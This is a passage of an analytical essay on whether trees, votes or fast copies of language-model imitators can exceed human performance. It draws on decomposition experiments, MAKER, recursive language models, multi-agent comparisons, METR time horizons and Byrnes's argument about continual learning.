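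In a second, branching task, finding a value of the function $h$ required two values of $g$, and each of those required two values of $f$. One call to GPT-3 listed the values to look up, other calls found them, and another combined the results.

| Depth | Nested, with steps | Nested, answer only | Branching, split into calls | Branching, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
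| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Writing out steps also gives a model more computation per question. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the short version with spaces until it was as long as the version with steps. GPT-3 did slightly worse, so the steps themselves helped. But accuracy still fell quickly with depth, especially in the branching task, where the number of calls grows exponentially and one wrong value can make the answer wrong.

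The researchers used examples to show GPT-3 how to break problems into steps. When they tried harder word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored 21% to 22%, hardly better than guessing, even with worked solutions to imitate. EleutherAI suspects that the steps in those solutions were too large. A solution might use the fact that distance is speed times time without stating it, so GPT-3 had to make that inference in a single step.

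In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, used a tree of language model calls to summarise novels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of how people can oversee AI on tasks that are hard to evaluate. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a novel, so a fixed program cut each book into pieces. The model summarised the pieces, then groups of summaries, until one summary was left. It first learned to imitate summaries by paid writers, then was trained by reinforcement learning on people's choices between pairs of summaries.

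For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and just over 15% got a 5. Human summaries sometimes got a 5 or 6 too, but their average score was much higher.

Many of the errors occurred because a worker saw too little of the text. One worker, given only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand, reported a marriage proposal, though the rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. The summary of a whole book could also omit a slowly growing resentment, because each sign of it was too small to mention in a chapter summary. People rated whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single stage, as we would expect if each level adds mistakes to those below it.

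Wu and colleagues also rated a version of the tree trained only by imitation, which at the largest model size was clearly worse than the version trained with reinforcement learning. The imitation-only version's best summary of Barack Obama's memoir gave two of its eight sentences to a woman with breast cancer and none to the election he won. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reinforcement learning version had learned from much more data. In a more even test on single passages, reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitation with 10,000 demonstrations, but doubling all these amounts put reinforcement learning clearly ahead. That test compared individual models, so it doesn't settle whether a tree of imitators can do more than one imitator.

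### A million steps without a mistake

Suppose a task has 200 steps and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time. If mistakes are independent and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is

$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

Now let three workers do each step separately and take the majority answer. A step goes wrong only if at least two of them do, so it succeeds with probability

$$0.99^3 + 3 \times 0.99^2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.9997$$

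and all 200 steps succeed about 94% of the time. Three times the work has turned a probable failure into a probable success.

Over a million steps, though, a majority of three would still make about 300 mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, use a better rule. They keep asking new workers until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a worker is right with probability $p$ and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins with probability

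$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and a lead of three, about one step in a million goes wrong. Each step takes slightly more than three votes on average, because the first three workers usually agree. A lead of four reduces the errors to about one in 100 million. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the task's length, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step.

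Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. In earlier tests, leading models asked to write out a whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks. MAKER got every move right with twenty disks by having fresh copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, vote on each move until one option led by three votes.

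Splitting the puzzle into single moves makes voting practical. If each worker wrote 1,000 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The system would need tens of thousands of attempts before two correct ones agreed.

However, the researchers supplied both the plan and the division into moves. Each prompt contained a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, so the worker only had to apply a stated rule once. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution rather than insight, and accept that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle. MAKER shows that unreliable workers can carry out a very long plan reliably. But its workers resemble the "human transistors" in the dispute over HCH, and Christiano and Yudkowsky never disagreed about whether those could follow a program.

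In an early extension, models proposed ways to split a task in two and voted on the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues report promising results on multiplying large numbers, where the model could use methods taught in school.

### When every vote is wrong

Two workers with the same average accuracy can benefit very differently from voting. Suppose both average 99% on a 200-step task. If the first has a 1% chance of failing at each step, voting makes it nearly perfect. If the second always fails at the same two steps, and only at those, voting doesn't improve it.

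If most workers make the same mistake at some step, voting makes failure there more likely, just as low-temperature sampling makes a model repeat a popular misconception every time.

In a trial on 10,000 moves, Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice and found no move that it got wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. These shared errors tended to come with rambling or badly formatted answers, so MAKER discarded any answer that broke the format or went over 750 tokens. This worked because the model's confusion showed in the length or format of its answers. A mistake that a model learned from its training data may come in a short, correctly formatted answer, which this filter would keep.

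A wrong plan does more damage than a hard step, because the workers can all do their jobs perfectly and still fail. If the strategy in MAKER's prompt had been wrong, the workers would have agreed on moves that didn't solve the problem. Nora's tree failed this way over the price of electricity, and asking a hundred people the same incomplete question wouldn't have helped. Workers could also vote on the plan, but that only helps if they don't all overlook the same thing.

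### Models that divide the work themselves

In some newer systems, the model itself breaks the problem into parts. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, send a subquestion to a fresh copy of itself, and continue with the copy's answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design, in which each copy is given only its own subproblem and the replies to its subquestions. This is very close to HCH with a language model in place of each human.

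Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a version for inputs that are too long to read. The system stores the input outside the model and tells the model how long it is and how it begins. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, and the code can call language models on as many parts as it likes. With more than one level, those models can do the same in turn. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini answering the calls:

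| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code but no calls | One level of calls | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program | 24 | 58 | 62 | 66 | 58 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0 | 88 | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every line | 44 | 36 | 56 | 57 | 58 |
| Questions that depend on nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 44 | 58 | 66 | 76 |

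Most of the gain in the first two rows comes from searching with code, not from a tree. The 1,000 documents contain at least 6 million tokens and GPT-5 can read only 272,000 at once, so it scored zero alone and 88 once it could search them with code. The last row is better evidence for trees, because GPT-5 can read the whole 32,000-token input at once, yet it almost always failed alone and did better with every added level. But the task divides unusually well, since it requires the same small judgement about a great many lines, and there were only 20 questions.

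Adding levels can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about a program fell from 66 without calls to 44 with three levels. The model often wrote code that didn't run, and every level added more chances for this to happen.

The same researchers tested how much the choice of decomposition matters, using problems made of many subproblems that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% of them alone, 50.6% when it could write code and call copies, and 65.6% when the researchers also gave it hints about how to divide the problems. The results by subject are more revealing:

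| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Dividing problems itself | With the researchers' hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse when it had to work out for itself how to divide the task, and a person's advice more than made up for the loss. Hubinger's condition for amplification was that people can always break a hard task into easier ones, but here, too, finding the easier tasks was sometimes harder than solving them.

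A model can learn some of this skill by imitation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 selected runs by a much larger model, and the smaller model's scores rose by a median of 28% across the four long-input tasks, none of which it had trained on. But it learned by copying how a stronger model divides work, whereas amplification needs a model that can learn this from people.

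### One agent with the same budget

Five agents use at least five times as much computing as one, so they should do better even if working together adds nothing. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from an earlier experiment on debate. A single run of a model averaged 67.0% accuracy, five agents that discussed their answers reached 71.5%, and a majority vote over five answers without discussion reached 74.7%. The gain came from having five answers, and discussion reduced it.

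Across the nine studies in the same audit, teams scored an average of about four points below a single model that could vote over several attempts or had a similar budget. Teams had beaten one quick answer from a single model in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when the single model was allowed those votes or that budget.

There is a simple theoretical reason to expect this. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team writes on the basis of $C$. Then

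$$I(Y; C) \ge I(Y; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing tells us about another. A summary of a file can't contain more information about the answer than the file does. An ideal agent with the whole file could write the team's messages itself and then answer as the team would, so it could always do at least as well. Real models are not ideal readers, which leaves room for a team to win.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in a row. They set the same limit on total reasoning tokens for the single agent and for each whole team. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the teams between 33.3% and 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6%, and the three kinds of team in which every worker saw the whole question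 nearly matched it, at 42.0% to 42.3%. The other two kinds, in which a planning model split the question into parts, averaged 38.7% and 39.9%.

A team of agents did beat the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the text with random ones. The team worked through the question in stages, and the single agent was more easily misled.

The kind of task matters even more. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, matching the total number of steps they could take. On financial analysis, a coordinator that divided the research among several agents raised the average success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. Some of these tasks didn't need to be divided.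 To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinator split the same task among three agents, assigning one to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

These comparisons help a developer decide how to spend a fixed budget. Amplification has a slightly different goal, because its trees are supposed to make use of far more computing than one worker could. Tran and Kiela's single agent, for example, gained less than a point when its budget grew tenfold. A tree that kept improving up to a million tokens would be valuable even if it wasted most of them, but teams of a few agents are much too small to show whether a tree would keep improving that far.

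### A theorem from a team of agents

In December 2026, a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind proved a case of the 1984 Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow $\sqrt{-5}$, for example, 6 is both $2 \times 3$ and $(1 + \sqrt{-5})(1 - \sqrt{-5})$. The class group measures how badly it fails, and the conjecture predicts the average size of certain parts of that group, one for each odd prime. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), mathematicians settled the case of the prime 3 in 1971 but couldn't even show that the average for 5 had an upper limit. The agents proved that this average is exactly 2, as predicted, and Lean confirmed the main theorems.

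The agents ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, and one mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided them. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents generated the arguments themselves. This is a good reason to doubt that groups of AI workers are incapable of insight.

It is much weaker evidence about trees of imitators. Today's leading models have also gone through reinforcement learning, which works especially well in mathematics, so each worker may already have been better at mathematics than the people it once imitated. Some of the plan may have come from Pagano. We would also need to know how far one copy of Gemini 4 could have got with the same computing budget before crediting the teamwork.

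An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train two kinds of worker from one base model. Both would learn to imitate the same people dividing questions, answering the small ones and combining the answers, but only the second would then be trained with reinforcement learning. They would test each kind alone and in trees of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 calls, and let the lone worker use as much computing as the tree for longer reasoning or voting.

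The problems would have to be too hard for any of the demonstrators to solve in the time they had. The researchers should be able to check the answers, but the workers should not, because a checker inside the tree would supply outside information much as a reward does. The base model's training text would also have to exclude anything written by models trained with reinforcement learning. Otherwise the supposedly pure imitators could copy what those models had learned from rewards.

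Suppose the imitators solved 10% of the problems alone and 12% in the largest tree, while the workers trained with reinforcement learning went from 40% to 70%. The tree would then mostly be amplifying an ability that came from reinforcement learning. If the imitators instead went from 10% to 50%, and were still improving as the tree grew, imitative amplification would have much better support than it has now. If they stayed near 10%, the researchers could rerun the trees with plans written by people. Success with those plans would mean that the imitators could solve the parts of a problem but couldn't divide it into those parts themselves.

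## Could a human-level imitator go further by running faster, longer or in many copies?

Running an imitator faster, for longer or in many copies would be simpler than dividing a problem among a tree of imitators. Suppose a model copies Nora so well that everything it writes is about as good as what she would have written. If it ran 100 times as fast as Nora, it would do a year of her thinking in under four days, and a developer with enough computers could run a thousand copies. No single decision would be better than Nora's, but together the copies could finish work that would take her several lifetimes. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imitators that beat people typically do so by carrying out human sequences of actions faster and more reliably.

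Extra time helps the copy only if it imitates Nora's thinking as well as her conclusions. A chess network that has learned only a grandmaster's moves does a fixed amount of computation per move, so more time won't make it play better. A network that also learned to write out the grandmaster's reasoning might play better with more time, but people record far more moves than reasoning.

### Speed, time and numbers

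Suppose Nora has three jobs that would each take her 1,000 hours. This is roughly how long they would take with faster thinking or with more copies:

| Job | One copy, 100 times as fast | 100 copies at Nora's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated one-hour problems | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| A proof in which each step depends on the one before | 10 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 10 hours of planning, then 990 hours of growing cells in a laboratory | 990 hours | 1,000 hours |

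METR would count the first job as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A typical long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Extra copies can attempt such a task repeatedly or try to split it up, but they can't start a step until the steps it depends on are done.

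Speed also improves quality when there is a deadline. Grandmasters play worse in fast games than in slow ones. A copy that reasoned like a grandmaster, but 100 times as fast, could fit three minutes of thought into two seconds and play fast games as well as the grandmaster plays slow ones. To play better than that, it would have to do more thinking than the grandmaster does in a slow game, and benefit from it.

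The laboratory job is a reason not to expect too much from fast researchers. AI research has a similar bottleneck, because experiments need computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. The study estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks these results rule out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Anthropic's models aren't pure imitators, but a fast imitator would also have to wait for experiments.

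### Can the copy learn as the original would?

Nora might finish the proof in 1,000 hours only because she would understand the subject much better by the 900th hour. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and notes that most current AI systems lack it. A model with fixed weights imitates Nora as she was when she supplied the data. To make the progress she would make, it would also have to imitate how she learns.

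Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that in practice a trained imitator won't keep improving as it runs for longer. Suppose a reinforcement learner starts by playing an Atari game at random and improves over a million moves by changing its weights. A second network is trained to predict those moves, and its weights are then fixed. Byrnes doesn't expect the second network to keep improving over the next ten million moves, as the first would. To do so, it would have to reproduce millions of changes to the first network's weights using only its own temporary activity. An ideal imitator that searched every possible program would find the learning algorithm itself, but training a real one only finds the weights that best predict the recorded moves.

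Byrnes thinks that a language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and even Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory. He doubts that it can imitate the process by which Joe changes, at least well enough for the copy to spend years building a field that isn't in the training data. He accepts that a model can imitate a few steps of learning within its context, the text it can see at once, so his objection applies to a century of thinking but not to a minute. He also says his argument doesn't show that language models can't reach superintelligence.

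Byrnes's clearest example is a model whose training data contain no linear algebra. Its developers then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires knowing what a matrix is. A language model has a fixed number of layers in which to work through all this, and it starts again at the first layer for every new token. A student who spends weeks with the same books changes her brain, so sentences that made no sense at first become easy.

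Nobody has run exactly this experiment, but Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) ran a similar one, described in *Introducing talkie*. They trained language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on English text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. They then showed the models a few programs in the modern language Python and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs and small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, changed a plus to a minus to make the decoding function. Larger models did slightly better, but all did far worse than models trained on the modern web.

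This fits Byrnes's prediction, though not conclusively. The models were small by current standards, and they saw a few examples instead of a textbook.

### Notes, other networks and retraining

One commenter on Byrnes's essay replied that a model doesn't have to understand everything within a single token, because it can write down what it has worked out about matrices, read that back, and use it to work on eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that such notes only add more textbook text, and that the textbooks probably already contained a good explanation. The commenter agreed that current models are bad at learning from their own notes and that pretraining might not teach it, but thought reinforcement learning could. If so, the ability wouldn't come from imitation.

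Others blamed the transformer rather than imitation. One commenter trained a different kind of network to imitate a strategy for choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The training runs were 50 choices long, but the network kept learning successfully up to the 100th choice. So a network can imitate a learner beyond the length of its training runs, at least when the learner has very little to remember. This strategy only tracks how often it has tried each machine and how much the machine paid.

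Such results are easy to overestimate. If you watch a friend take 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, and then do it in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent, not how to learn. Byrnes suggests a better test, which is to end the recording while the original is still improving and see whether the copy goes on to do better than anything in the recording. He found no clear example of this in the papers commenters offered.

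The most practical reply is that a copy could work for a few months with a long context, and its developers could then train a new model on the best of its work. One commenter estimated that ten million tokens would hold about a year of speech by someone who talks a lot, such as a teacher. Byrnes answers that the learning would then come from the program that assembles the data and updates the weights, not from imitation. That is partly a question of terminology, and it might not matter to a developer if the new model is a better researcher.

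But something still has to select the best work. Lean can do this for proofs. Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could come up with useful new concepts and get them into their own weights.

If retraining worked, it would give the copies an advantage people don't have. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel imagines billions of humanlike intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn. A thousand copies of Nora could each study a different subject for a month, and the next model would start with the knowledge from all thousand.

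### Drift

A long run also takes the copy further from its training data. At 100 times normal speed, it would do a century of thinking in a year, and nobody has recorded a century of one person's thought. The data has plenty of examples of how people start a project, but forty years in, the copy would be reading its own notes about ideas that nobody else has had, and it would have little evidence of what Nora would write next. The imitation would be least reliable at the stage when the extra thinking is supposed to be useful.

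Mistakes make this worse, as they did for the kart that drove off its track. If a copy has even a 0.1% chance per day of accepting a false result that all its later work depends on, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten years of thinking. The daily risk would probably rise as the copy's ideas became less familiar.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studied imitators in environments that never restart, where one mistake can lead to completely different events. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and asks for help with the leftover probability. If it gives one action 60% and the only alternative 25%, it asks the demonstrator the remaining 15% of the time. It quickly comes to ask less often as it learns.

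This would be harder with a very fast copy of Nora. If she took an hour to answer a question, the copy would wait the equivalent of 100 hours at its own speed. Once the copy had done 40 years' worth of work, she would also have a lot to read before she could answer. And she could only say what she thinks now, not what she would have thought after 40 years on the problem.

One could try to skip the long run by asking a model to predict what Nora would write after 40 more years. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a predictor might produce work that no person in its data could have produced, if its prompt implies that people capable of that work will exist. But the model has no examples of Nora's writing after those 40 years, so its prediction might be no more reliable than the long run.

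Developers could instead restart the copy every week with a summary of its work so far. That would keep the copy closer to situations that people have recorded, but it would turn the project into a relay, with week-long turns instead of the ten-minute turns that Ought's programmers had.

### How agents do on longer tasks

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show how success changes with task length. But the agents had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so we can't infer how far imitation alone would get.

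Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the software tasks that take a person about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, that length was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide partly because METR had few tasks that long.

These figures fall sharply if we require more reliability. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a commenter notes that the same model's horizon at 80% reliability was only 27 minutes. If the agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, we would expect about 93 minutes, so a constant rate doesn't explain the results well. It seems more likely that the agent lacks the skills for some short tasks but has them for some long ones.

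*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Extending the length of tasks AI can do from 30 minutes to five hours is therefore a much bigger advance than extending it from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

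*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that needed judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, where they were worse than people. The article attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning.

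The gap may be even larger in everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, extrapolated from benchmark scores to an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026. OpenAI's central estimate for real work inside the company was 1/133 of that, or about 12 minutes. But the 26.7 hours was not measured, and some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

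How far an imitator can go by running longer depends mostly on how much it gains from extra time on the same task. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes this gain from the model's starting performance. A newer model can have a longer horizon because it starts from a higher level, even if it gains no more from each extra hour. The evidence on extra time is mixed. The Claude models in OWE-Bench kept gaining from longer time limits, but Tran and Kiela's single agent gained almost nothing from a larger budget.

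Byrnes doesn't think success on eight-hour programming tasks shows continual learning. He argues that someone who had already read two billion lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what they knew. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so a newcomer can do them. A commenter worried that ten years ago the same reasoning would have ruled out AI doing these tasks, since they also involve some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code.

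### Would fast copies be enough for safety research?

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Just imitate humans* had doubts about the method's safety, but otherwise liked the idea of imitating AI safety researchers and letting the imitations solve the remaining problems. The copies wouldn't have to be cleverer than the people they imitate. A thousand of them, running 100 times as fast as a person, would do 100,000 years of thinking in a year. They could work in short stretches to limit drift, and start with problems that need no new field of science. One of Byrnes's commenters similarly argues that AI might automate AI research in general without much new learning, because statistics, machine learning and related fields already have well-developed concepts and many easy improvements remain. If so, the same could be true of AI safety research.

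The case against is that safety research may be limited more by a lack of new ideas than by a lack of research time. If the solution depends on concepts that nobody has yet, researchers who can't learn new concepts could spend 100,000 years reworking existing ones. In METR's November update, models designed new tests of AI systems, a common kind of safety work, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Those models were trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

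Meanwhile, other developers could build systems that do keep learning, so slow progress by the copies could be as bad as none. Letting the copies learn too might solve that problem, but it would weaken the reason for trusting them, which is that they act as Nora would. After decades of learning from their own work, they might act quite differently, and Nora would have no good way to tell whether she would have changed the same way.
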